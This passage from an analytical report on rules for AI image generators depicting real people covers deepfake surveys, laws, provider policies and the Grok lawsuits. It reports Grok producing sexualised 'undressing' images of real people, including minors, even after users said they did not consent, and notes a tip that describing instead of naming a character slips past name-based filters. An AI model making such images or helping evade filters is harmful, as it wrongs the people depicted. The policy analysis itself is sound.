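Contextual integrity depends on norms, and surveys are one way to find out what they are. In *Violation of my body*, 315 people in the United States judged hypothetical deepfakes of themselves made without their consent. The 18 scenarios varied what the person seemed to be doing, who had made the deepfake and why. Respondents strongly opposed making such deepfakes, opposed sharing them even more, and objected most to those showing sexual acts. Their answers also varied with their relationship to the creator, their gender and their attitudes to sexual consent.

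Some respondents found it more acceptable to seek out such deepfakes than to make or share them. They may have thought that watching an existing video adds little harm, or judged viewers gently because they could imagine being one. This leniency doesn't excuse a person who asks an image generator for a sexual picture, because the request creates the picture.

Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about sexual deepfakes, again using short scenarios. Respondents strongly condemned the deepfakes. They thought it was worse to target an intimate partner than a celebrity, and worse to distribute the content than to make it only for personal use. The finding about partners is useful for writing a rule, because a user who writes "she's my girlfriend" may expect this to count in favour of a sexual picture,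 while the public seems to regard such a picture as a betrayal of trust. It is less clear that companies should follow the public in being more lenient about celebrities, who did not agree to such pictures either.

An older study, *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021), found that Americans considered making and spreading deepfake pornography as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. In its main survey, of a representative sample of American adults, most people wanted the creators to be criminally punished. The agreement between studies five years apart is reassuring, because image generators changed a great deal in between.

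This is good evidence about sexual pictures but weaker evidence about other kinds. The surveys varied who made the picture, whom it showed and what happened to it, but not the relationship between the people in it. To learn about the neighbours' kiss, researchers could show the same picture to three groups and tell one that the two people are married to each other, another that they are strangers, and the third that each is married to someone else. They could also survey people in more countries, because an American sample can't show how dangerous an innocent picture of a couple is in Kohistan.

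### People could always fake pictures

The Tydings leaflet shows that composite scenes are much older than AI, but making one in 1950 took photographs, skill and a reason to go to the trouble. The leaflet's makers had a reason because Tydings was a senator. An ordinary shopkeeper had little to fear because hardly anyone would have bothered. People who conclude from the leaflet that image generators need no special rules overlook how this effort protected private people.

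Bariach and colleagues point out that even deepfake software used to require a lot of technical skill, except for narrow uses such as swapping faces. Now anyone who can type a sentence can get a realistic picture. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) adds that generative AI may worsen image-based sexual abuse, because sexualised pictures of real people now cost less and take less skill to make. On X, Grok could also post its pictures as public replies, so users didn't have to find an audience.

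A better version of the objection is that people will stop believing pictures once fakes are everywhere. This may happen with politicians, whose pictures journalists and rivals check, but it will probably happen more slowly with neighbours. A picture of two people from the same street kissing is plausible, so it won't arouse suspicion as a picture of the Pope with satanists would, and no fact-checker will look at it. Even if people stopped believing pictures completely, the harms that don't depend on belief would remain, and honest photographs would become less useful.

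### Pictures nobody else sees

Some users say that a picture they keep to themselves can't hurt anyone. The philosopher Carl Öhman examined the sexual version of this argument in 2020 and called it the pervert's dilemma. Many people accept all three of these statements:

1. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong, even if nobody else ever sees it.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone is not wrong.
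3. There is no morally important difference between the two, since both are private images that the real person never sees.

Three claims about deepfake pornography can't all be true: making it without the person's consent is wrong, privately fantasizing about that person is acceptable, and there is no morally relevant difference between the two. Öhman thought the third claim only looks true when we consider one user in isolation. As a whole, deepfake pornography overwhelmingly uses women's likenesses and helps to degrade women as a group, which an individual's private daydream does not. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, similarly treats these pictures as a way of exercising power over women.

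This explains why the practice matters, but it gives a man little basis for complaint if his flatmate makes a sexual picture of him. Adrienne de Ruiter's *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) argues that people have a right to some control over realistic digital footage of themselves, and that a deepfake violates this right by showing them in a way they would object to, whether or not it deceives anyone. Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about pornography, arguing that making it with someone's likeness or photograph without their consent is enough to wrong them. Both arguments give the man a basis for complaint. De Ruiter's applies more widely, perhaps too widely, because people can object to almost any picture of themselves, including a mildly unflattering one at a birthday party.

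Private use therefore doesn't excuse sexual scenes, but it is a stronger defense for milder ones. Most of the harms that Bariach and colleagues list depend on other people seeing the picture, since the person who made it knows that it is fake. A user who makes a picture of themselves next to an old school friend and keeps it on their phone doesn't wrong anyone.

The colleague's embrace is a harder case. Suppose the colleague finds out that the user has made forty such pictures and shown them to no one. No viewer has been misled, but the colleague now has to share an office with somebody who has spent evenings inventing a romance between them. Unlike a daydream, the pictures leave files that someone can find, and the user had to ask a company to draw each one, which the company can decline to do. These are reasons to refuse repeated requests for romantic scenes with the same coworker, but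 not a single friendly embrace.

### What a label cures

Another proposal is to allow the picture and label it as generated. A label addresses deception, so it should help most with scenes that do harm only if people believe them. As this predicts, Kugler and Pace found that labelling deepfakes as fictional made them seem substantially less wrong to respondents, except when they were pornographic. Respondents also minded non-pornographic deepfakes less if they didn't show inherently defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use.

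The complaints against xAI also suggest that a sexual deepfake can harm someone even when viewers know it is fake. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that an anonymous woman alleges Grok turned a fully clothed photo of her into a revealing bikini picture and posted it on X. Viewers had good reason to know the picture was generated, since it came from Grok's own account. She still worried that her employer or coworkers would see it, and she missed work while trying to get it removed. Mahr also argues that the main harm of sexual deepfakes comes from making and circulating them without consent, not from deceiving viewers.

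Labels are more useful for the envelope and the embrace, as long as viewers see and understand them. The caption on the Tydings leaflet called the picture a composite, but many readers probably missed the word or didn't know what it meant. Those who understood it could still take the picture as a hint that the two men were close.

People also remove labels, sometimes just by cropping a screenshot. If each person who reposts a picture keeps the label with probability 0.8, the chance that it is still there after five reposts is

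0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Hidden provenance marks can survive some kinds of copying, but they don't help a colleague who glances at the picture in a group chat without checking for them.

Most labels are also too vague for composite scenes. "Made with AI" applies equally to a real photo of two colleagues with improved lighting and to a picture of an embrace that never took place. A viewer who sees this label on half the pictures on their phone may assume that the software only brightened the sky. A short caption such as "Dad added from an older photo" or "Sam couldn't make it" would be more honest for the family portrait and the picture with the missing friend, and wouldn't spoil either. This kind of caption works badly for the picture of the neighbours kissing. "These two have never kissed" corrects the false claim, but people on their street will wonder why somebody wanted the picture.

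## What the law forbids and what depicted people can do

Someone shown embracing a colleague in a generated picture has fewer legal options than someone shown nude. Several countries have recently passed laws against making or sharing nude or sexual pictures of a real person, whether real or generated, without that person's consent. Most other composite scenes fall under older laws on reputation, privacy and personal data, which often help only after someone has shown the picture to others.

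### Intimate pictures

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic generated one. Platforms that host users' posts must let people report such pictures and remove them, with any copies, within 48 hours, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Newsroom America reports that the FTC sent warning letters about this duty to a dozen websites in May 2026. The Act doesn't forbid making a picture and keeping it. Its definition of an intimate picture essentially requires nudity or explicit sex, so it doesn't cover a kiss or, normally, a bikini.

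The law in England and Wales goes further. Sharing an intimate picture without consent, or threatening to, was already a crime there, even if AI had generated the picture. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, noted that from 6 February 2026 it would also be unlawful to create such a picture or ask for one. A user who generates a sexual picture of a flatmate without consent can therefore break the law even without sharing it. The definition of an intimate picture is also wider and can include someone in underwear. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

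The European Union's ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the rule as requiring consent "for that generation or manipulation". General permission to use someone's face would not be enough, nor would a user's claim that the person agreed. If the picture shows two people, both must consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that touching up an existing nude doesn't count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the body and doesn't change the nature of any sexual activity.

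The ban applies differently to providers of a system and organisations that use it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such pictures. A provider also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. An organisation using the system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such pictures. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People who use AI for purely personal reasons have no duties under the AI Act, so national criminal law has to deal with them.

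TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that Minnesota banned nudification services from 1 August 2026, with fines of $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. xAI sued the state, arguing that the law violates free speech and could cover its satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, thinks people should shun such apps but considers the law badly drafted and "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

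### Reputation, privacy and portraits

None of these rules helps someone shown in a clothed embrace or taking an envelope of cash. That person must rely on laws that mostly predate image generators.

Defamation law protects people against false statements of fact that damage their reputation. A picture can count as such a statement, and showing it to one other person can be enough. American public officials have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That is normally hard to prove, but not against a user who ordered a fake picture and passed it off as real. In England the claimant must show serious harm to their reputation.

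A clear label can defeat a defamation claim, however humiliating the picture. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a defamation claim by Ann Charleston and Ian Smith, who played a married couple in the soap opera *Neighbours*. The *News of the World* had printed pictures of their faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The accompanying article explained that the makers of a computer game had used the actors' faces without permission. The Lords assumed that ordinary readers would read the article and so would not think worse of the actors.

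Many American states also recognise a claim called false light. It applies when someone publicises a false impression of a person that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and knows it is false or recklessly disregards whether it is. The impression doesn't have to damage the person's reputation. A tabloid used a photo of Nellie Mitchell, an Arkansas newspaper carrier in her nineties, to illustrate an invented story about a 101-year-old carrier who quit because she was pregnant. The publisher argued that nobody could have believed it. A jury rejected her defamation claim but found for her on false light, and an appeals court upheld that finding in 1992. False light is less useful to private people because it requires wide publicity, and showing a picture to nine coworkers is normally not enough. Texas, Minnesota and England don't recognise the claim.

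The GDPR treats a recognisable photo as personal data, but it exempts purely personal or household activities. A user who makes a family portrait for the living room doesn't need a legal ground for using their sister's face. The exemption ends when someone publishes the picture to the world. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply an earlier version of the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. The exemption also doesn't cover the company that provides the image generator, so the company has duties towards the sister even when the user has none.

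Portrait rights give people some control over their image without requiring them to prove damage. Under a German law of 1907, anyone who distributes or publicly displays a person's portrait generally needs that person's consent, with exceptions that include events of contemporary history. For ten years after a death, the surviving spouse and children must give consent instead. A widow in Germany may therefore be able to object to an online portrait that shows only her late husband and his ex-wife. French criminal law is unusually relevant to composite scenes. It punishes publishing a montage of someone's image or words without their consent, unless it is obviously a montage or is labeled as one. Since 2024, the law has expressly covered AI-generated pictures.

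Chinese law comes closest to requiring consent before anyone makes the picture. Since 2021, the Civil Code has forbidden making, using or publishing someone's portrait without consent, with exceptions such as news reporting. Under rules on "deep synthesis" that took effect in January 2023, a service that lets users edit faces must prompt them to inform the person whose face is being edited and get that person's separate consent. "Separate" means that general terms of service are not enough. But the company only has to prompt the user, and it could do that with a checkbox like the one the calculation above showed to be weak.

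In 2025 the Danish government proposed changing the country's copyright law to give people a right to their own likeness. They could object if anyone published a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without consent. The right would last until 50 years after their death, with exceptions for satire and parody. Like the German law, the proposal concerns publication, so it wouldn't stop someone from making a picture of a neighbour and keeping it.

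The EU's AI Act also requires organisations to disclose deepfakes, and its definition covers a realistic picture of two real people embracing. According to Cooley, the disclosure duties for new systems have applied since 2 August 2026, and older generators had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. A political campaign that posts the picture of the councillor must disclose that it is AI-generated, but a private user who sends the picture of the embrace to a friend does not have to.

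### Three requests under these laws

The table assumes that the pictures look real, that nobody in them agreed, and that the user shares them without a label.

| | Embrace, sent to the office chat | Kiss, sent to people on the street | Envelope, posted before an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-image laws | Don't apply | Almost certainly don't apply | Don't apply |
| Defamation | Possible if it suggests an affair | Possible if either neighbour is married to someone else | Strong claim, since it accuses both people of a crime |
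| False light, where it exists | Audience probably too small | Audience probably too small | Probably applies |
| GDPR duties of the user | Likely, since an office chat is hardly a household | Uncertain | Yes |
| GDPR duties of the provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU duty to disclose | Not for a private user | Not for a private user | Yes for a campaign |

The envelope picture carries the greatest legal risk, and rightly so. Both the councillor and the shopkeeper can sue. A cartoon on the same theme would be much safer because readers would take it as commentary.

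The picture of the neighbours kissing shows a gap in these laws. If both neighbours are single, a defamation claim would probably fail because kissing someone isn't disgraceful. The picture isn't intimate enough for the new laws to apply, and thirty people on one street are unlikely to count as the public, even though their opinions are the ones that matter to the neighbours. In much of the United States the neighbours may have no good claim. In Germany or France they might have one once the user distributes the picture, and in China they could object to its creation.

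The embrace falls into the same gap, especially if the user shows it to no one. A colleague who learns of forty such pictures may get help from the employer or from harassment law, but both depend on how the user behaves towards the colleague. The most protective laws mostly cover nudity and publication, but clothed pictures that circulate among a few acquaintances can also harm private people. Companies can't close this gap by copying the law into their rules, so they have to decide for themselves whether their models should depict two private people kissing.

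### Grok and the regulators

In late 2025, X built Grok's image editor into its social network. Users could have Grok alter a photo from a stranger's post and then share the result on X. By January 2026, users were making thousands of "undressing" pictures an hour, some of them of minors, according to TechSpot.

On 14 January X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block such pictures in countries where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). Blocking by country protects people poorly because it depends on where the user is. Someone in a country without such a law could still make such a picture of a woman who lives in London, and her neighbours could see it. In early February Reuters found that, despite the new limits, Grok still made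 sexualised pictures even when users warned it that the people shown didn't consent, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal pictures by the separate Grok app. Britain's Online Safety Act covers only services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography, so a chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Ofcom can therefore act when Grok posts a picture of an undressed woman on X, where other users can see it. It generally can't act when a chatbot gives a non-pornographic picture to one user in a private conversation, though the user may be committing a crime in both cases.

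In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had not yet reached a finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission and Britain's data protection regulator have also opened investigations.

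Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI and their parent company SpaceX on 23 November 2026. Both states claim under consumer protection law that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 per wilful violation, and Oregon up to $25,000. Virginia's attorney general said that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", as quoted in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026). New Mexico then filed a suit that also names Elon Musk personally and alleges that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026). The claims in all three suits are only allegations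 so far.

### User or provider

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, puts the blame on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. This was its first suit against a user, and it came while others were suing xAI on the opposite theory, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out. The pictures showed adults as well as children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. In its reply to Virginia and Oregon, X's safety team said that users had deliberately got around the safeguards.

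Users deserve much of the blame. They choose the person and the scene, and only they know whether a neighbour agreed. But pursuing them individually is slow. xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts over child-exploitation images, and that its reports led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 214 suspended accounts. Some cases will still be under way and some people will have had several accounts, but the ratio is low for pictures that are illegal almost everywhere. It would be far lower for fake pictures of two people embracing.

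A company that relies on its terms of use also has to show them to users. In a separate privacy case, a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The dispute was about where users may sue, so it doesn't settle who is liable for a deepfake. But a rule against generating undressed images of people is unlikely to deter users who never noticed it.

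Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is testing the provider's responsibility by suing xAI in London's High Court for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Her claim covers images including a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". The company says it removed that video and other images that broke its terms. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining images as AI-generated and implausible, so she can't expect privacy in them. It also says it didn't determine what users wrote in their prompts.

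The first argument would make sense in a defamation case. It is weaker in a privacy case, because English judges have held that information can be private whether or not it is true, and because much of the harm of sexual pictures doesn't depend on anyone believing them. As for the prompts, xAI did considerably more than follow instructions if Asato is right that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, took images from across the internet and published the results from its own account.

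American companies may have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provides. It is doubtful whether this covers a picture that the company's own model drew. The consumer protection suits partly avoid the question, since they concern what the companies told the public. In California, a judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The women may keep their names secret, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. A lawsuit under their real names would draw more attention to the pictures. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable.

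Providers should share responsibility with users for sexual pictures of real people. The provider receives the photo and the request, can recognise nudity, and loses little of value by refusing. The EU's test for providers is sensible here because it depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable and the safeguards were reasonable. A company that tried hard to prevent misuse but missed one clever workaround would probably comply, but a company whose system produces nude images of strangers on request would not.

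Strict liability for every bad picture would make companies far too cautious. Suppose a provider earns five cents from a picture and faces Minnesota's fine of $500,000 if the picture turns out to be unlawful. Refusing pays as soon as the chance of a fine exceeds

0.05 / 500,000 = 1 in 10,000,000

Almost any beach photo carries more risk than that. The system can't tell a couple from two colleagues, so if the same liability covered false embraces, the provider would probably stop depicting real people together at all, even in family portraits. For ordinary scenes, the user should therefore be primarily liable for passing off a false picture as real. The provider should still be liable if it ignored a known objection or, as with Meta's tagging feature, supplied the strangers' photos itself.

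### Complaining without a lawyer

Few private people can afford a High Court case, so most depend on removal requests. In the United States, these requests are fairly simple for intimate pictures. A valid request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act needs a signature, enough information to find the picture, a short good-faith statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details, according to Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*. If a platform doesn't remove the picture within 48 hours, the person can report the platform to the FTC. Adults can also use StopNCII, which makes a digital fingerprint of an intimate picture so that participating platforms can block copies. In Britain, Ofcom directs under-18s to the Report Remove service and adults to the Revenge Porn Helpline.

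The neighbours can't use these services for an image of a clothed kiss, but they can report it under a platform's own rules. In the EU, they can also ask whoever published it to erase their data. A US bill that would let people report AI deepfakes for removal has cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee, though some senators had free-speech concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

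Google offers a complaint form for people whose likeness somebody has put into a picture or video with its Gemini app without their explicit consent. The picture doesn't have to be sexual, so in principle the form covers both the embrace and the kiss. It works like this:

1. The person signs in with a personal Google account. They must be at least 18 and live where Google offers selfie verification.
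2. They take a selfie and pass a liveness check, so that Google can compare them with the person in the picture.
3. They give their full legal name and country and upload the picture. They may add a link and a screenshot, for instance of the group chat where it appeared.
4. Google's software checks whether Google's AI made the picture. If it decides that it didn't, the person can't submit the complaint.

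If Google upholds the complaint, it may block or restrict the account of the user who made the picture. It doesn't treat the complaint form as a removal request, and people who believe the picture is illegal must use a different form. Google also says it can't give updates on an investigation. The colleague might therefore stop the user from making more pictures with Gemini, but the complaint wouldn't remove the forty on the user's phone or the one in the office chat.

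The selfie check is reasonable, since without it people could get strangers' accounts blocked by pretending to be the victim. But it excludes anyone who complains on another person's behalf. The widow can't report a picture of her late husband because her selfie wouldn't match his face. Children can't use the form themselves. Either neighbour can complain alone, which helps if the other would rather forget about it.

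The bigger obstacle is that people have to know about the picture and have a copy of it. Imagine 1,000 people whom users have put into unwanted pictures. Suppose 30% ever hear of it, half of those get hold of a copy, a third of those think of trying Google's form, and half of those are willing to scan their face for it. The number of complaints is then

1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × ⅓ × 0.5 = 25

These shares are invented, but the first one limits all the rest, and it is probably lowest for private people. Celebrities have fans and agents who tell them about fakes, while a shopkeeper may be the last person in town to see the envelope. When a company gets someone's data from another person, the GDPR normally requires it to inform the person the data is about within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company whose image generator receives only an unnamed face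 can usually rely on this exception. Sora could show people the drafts made with their likeness because they had registered it, but the two neighbours haven't registered theirs anywhere.

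## How providers write the rule

The law leaves most clothed pictures of private people to the companies that run image generators, so the wording of their rules matters a great deal. A company usually has several texts that apply to a request such as one to show two neighbours kissing. These texts can disagree, but people often quote one as if it were the whole rule.

### Terms, specification and monitor policy

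Terms of use are a contract with the user and don't themselves stop the generator from making a picture. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, someone who breaks the rules can lose access to the company's systems.

A behaviour specification is a written account of what a system should do with each kind of request. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company writes it mainly for people, such as staff, users and policymakers, and usually uses it to describe behaviour it hopes to reach within about three months. The Model Spec covers the model but not the rest of the product, and leaves out some of the company's internal policy distinctions.

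A safety monitor, the separate model that checks the prompt, the uploaded photos and the output, needs a more detailed policy because it has to decide, for example, whether a kiss on the cheek counts as romantic. Companies rarely publish this policy. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a monitor that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, but the card doesn't include them.

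A user who gets the picture of the neighbours may still have broken the terms. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* warn that an input the system doesn't block isn't necessarily allowed. Monitors also block pictures that the terms permit, such as one of a user kissing his wife. He will probably never learn why. Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright*, a help page from a platform that offers other companies' models, says that providers don't reveal which word or part of an image caused a block, and that the same prompt sometimes passes on a second try.

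Companies have a reason to keep their policies secret, since a detailed policy would help people get around it. Scenario already advises customers who own a character to describe it instead of naming it, because this gets past most name-based filters. But a company could publish what it has decided about kisses and cash envelopes without publishing how its monitor detects them, and anyone can already find out whether a generator refuses to depict a kiss by requesting an image of one.

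### Three wordings at OpenAI

OpenAI's usage policies forbid using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A user breaks this rule only if the person didn't consent and the picture could pass for a real one. The rule therefore allows a cartoon of a colleague without consent, or a realistic picture with it. An earlier version of the policies had the same clause, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't list it among the changes.

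OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated a week before the new usage policies took effect, are stricter. They forbid using the models' ability to accept images "to reproduce the likeness of any person without express consent". This applies whether or not the result could confuse anyone, so even the cartoon needs the colleague's express consent if the user works from a photo. The clause covers only features that take images as input, so it doesn't stop users from asking for a senator by name.

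OpenAI's July 2025 guide required explicit consent before anyone edited a picture of a real person. The guide may no longer apply, since *Terms & policies*, OpenAI's index of its rules, doesn't list it. This makes little practical difference, because the service terms contain much the same requirement.

The table applies the two current texts to requests where nobody has consented.

| Request | Breaks the usage policies? | Breaks the service terms? |
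|---|---|---|
| Realistic family portrait from photos | Possibly, since strangers could take it for a photograph | Yes |
| Cartoon of a colleague from a photo | No | Yes |
| Realistic picture of a senator, by name only | Yes, if it could pass for real | No |
| Realistic picture of the neighbours kissing, from photos | Yes | Yes |

Taken literally, the service terms forbid the family portrait even if the sister consents, because the late father can't consent. OpenAI is very unlikely to intend this, since it promotes pictures of real people and memories. The same section still mentions the Sora feed and cameos, more than six months after Sora closed, so the company may not have revised it with its current image products in mind. The clause gives OpenAI grounds to act against nearly anyone who uploads another person's photo, but honest users can learn very little from it about which pictures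 the company objects to.

### Other companies' rules

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent". Under the GDPR's household exemption, a European who makes a family portrait for the living room normally doesn't legally need consent, so this clause doesn't require it either. The policy also forbids impersonating someone, living or dead, without disclosure and with intent to deceive. Google may make exceptions, such as for artistic or documentary work.

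Google's help page on enforcing its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* is broader than the policy itself. It lists "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse, without mentioning what the law requires. A user who wants to add the missing friend could reasonably go ahead after reading the policy but decide not to after reading the help page. Users who repeatedly violate the policy can lose access to Google's AI products or have their whole Google account restricted, though they can appeal.

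Luma AI, which generates images and video, has one of the few policies that mention particular kinds of contact. Its *Content Policy* (2026) lets users upload only pictures of themselves or of people who have given explicit, informed consent, and repeats this rule for features such as "hug" and "kiss". Sexualised pictures require documented consent. Another clause forbids uploading someone's picture without permission in order to make something that could pass for a real event or that shows them in a harmful light. That clause would be unnecessary if every upload of another person already needed consent, so it is unclear how strictly Luma applies the general rule.

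The August 14 acceptable use policy from SpaceXSI (2026), the company behind Grok, has no general consent requirement for depicting people. Users may not undress real people, impersonate them deceptively, defame them or portray them in a false light. The false light rule applies even in Texas, where courts don't recognise false light as a legal claim. Users also may not alter someone's likeness to show them in an "intimate or sexual context". A kiss could count as intimate, and the policy doesn't specify whether the couple's agreement would make a difference.

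Midjourney's guidelines treat famous and private people alike and forbid pictures of them that someone could use for harassment, defamation or other harm. Almost any picture of a person could be used that way, even a family portrait, so the wording gives moderators nearly complete discretion. The guidelines also cover pictures a user makes in private and forbid misleading recipients about what a picture is.

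Two companies have based rules on whether a real person's face appears. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site, which hosts image models and pictures shared by users, would remove all depictions of real people, famous or private, however innocent. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character looks like Harrison Ford. ByteDance restricted its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. The operators of its Chinese app announced that they would no longer accept "real-human-like" photos or videos as references, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Sixth Tone reported that the system blocked uploads of celebrity faces and required users to verify their identity before generating videos of themselves.

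In the table, a blank means that the company's published or reported rule on real people doesn't depend on that point.

| Rule | Missing consent | Deception | Sexual content | Fame | Any real face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | If the picture could also confuse people | Yes | Yes | | |
| OpenAI, service terms | Yes, for uploads | | | | |
| Google, policy | Where the law requires consent | Yes | Yes | | |
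| Google, help page | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Luma AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, without documented consent | | |
| SpaceXSI | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Midjourney | | Yes | Yes | Offensive pictures of celebrities | |
| Seedance | Yes, through verification | | | Yes | Yes |
| Civitai | | | | | Yes |

Meta's position is less clear. According to PhotoWorkout, it removed the Instagram tagging feature in July but kept the Muse Image model. The protections Meta described at the time covered violent, sexual and defamatory pictures. Apple drew a similar complaint over a demonstration at its 2026 developer conference. In *Generating Images of Real People Without Their Consent*, a post on Apple's developer forum, jouzas objected that the company had shown how to turn any photo of a person into a new photorealistic picture, and asked it to at least display a warning.

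A provider's written policy is a poor guide to what its image generator does. Google's policy requires less consent than Luma's, yet Scenario found Google's Gemini strict on real people and the most restrictive image model on its platform overall. It also found OpenAI's GPT Image "very strict on real people" and Recraft the most lenient. These findings are impressions from Scenario's customers, many of whom probably make game art, and the same models can behave differently elsewhere. Google, for example, encourages users of its own app to put their families in pictures.

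### Four designs

Most of these rules do one of four things: ban all depictions of real people, allow them unless they are harmful, require the user's attestation, or require a verified likeness.

A ban suits Civitai, which distributes models, better than it suits an ordinary image generator. Once someone has downloaded a model that draws a particular woman, the site can't check which scenes they put her in, so it can't allow portraits while preventing pornography. A ban also means staff don't have to judge who consented. But Civitai's immediate reason was money. It described the removal as a condition for continuing talks with payment partners, and it was about to suspend credit card payments, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. It also cited the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornography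 and depictions of celebrities under the same financial pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

The ban made the models harder to find but didn't get rid of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised to download them and reupload them to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models. The ban is also harder to enforce for private people, because a moderator can recognise a film star but not somebody's former girlfriend. Civitai hoped to bring back models of real people once the industry had standards for verifying consent.

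The case for allowing pictures unless they are harmful is that most requests are innocent and refusals do harm that nobody records. Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* gives the example of OpenAI's model, which, before the company changed its approach, refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier, as if being heavy were an insult. A harm-based rule avoids such mistakes, but the harm in a composite scene often depends on facts outside the picture, so a system that checks for harmful content will not flag two adults kissing.

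Under an attestation rule, the provider asks the user, the only person present who may know whether the people depicted consented. The rule lets users depict relatives who would never enrol themselves, and it makes clear that a user who lied is to blame. Luma's version is weaker than a checkbox because users give the assurance by using the platform and may never have read it. Even a checkbox adds little evidence of consent, as calculated above.

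Verified likeness gives the best evidence that a person agreed to be depicted at all. Seedance shows how it can work without a social network like Sora's. Comfy's *Unlock Seedance 2.0 Real Human Video Generation* explains that the system requires verification for real people but not for invented portraits. ByteDance's server checks which kind a user has uploaded and rejects protected content. According to the reseller APIYI, a real performer has to pass a liveness check, and the user then adds the photos to a group of files reserved for that performer. APIYI reports that the newer Seedance 2.5 treats faces the same way. People might still get a lightly altered real face accepted as an invented one. Even when two performers have each passed the check, that doesn't mean they agreed to be shown kissing.

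| | Ban | Allow unless harmful | Attestation | Verified likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family portrait | Refused | Made | Made if the user vouches for everyone | Refused, since the father can't verify |
| Missing friend | Refused | Made | Made if the user vouches for everyone | Made once all seven friends have verified |
| Colleague's embrace | Refused | Made | Made if the user vouches for the colleague | Made if both have verified |
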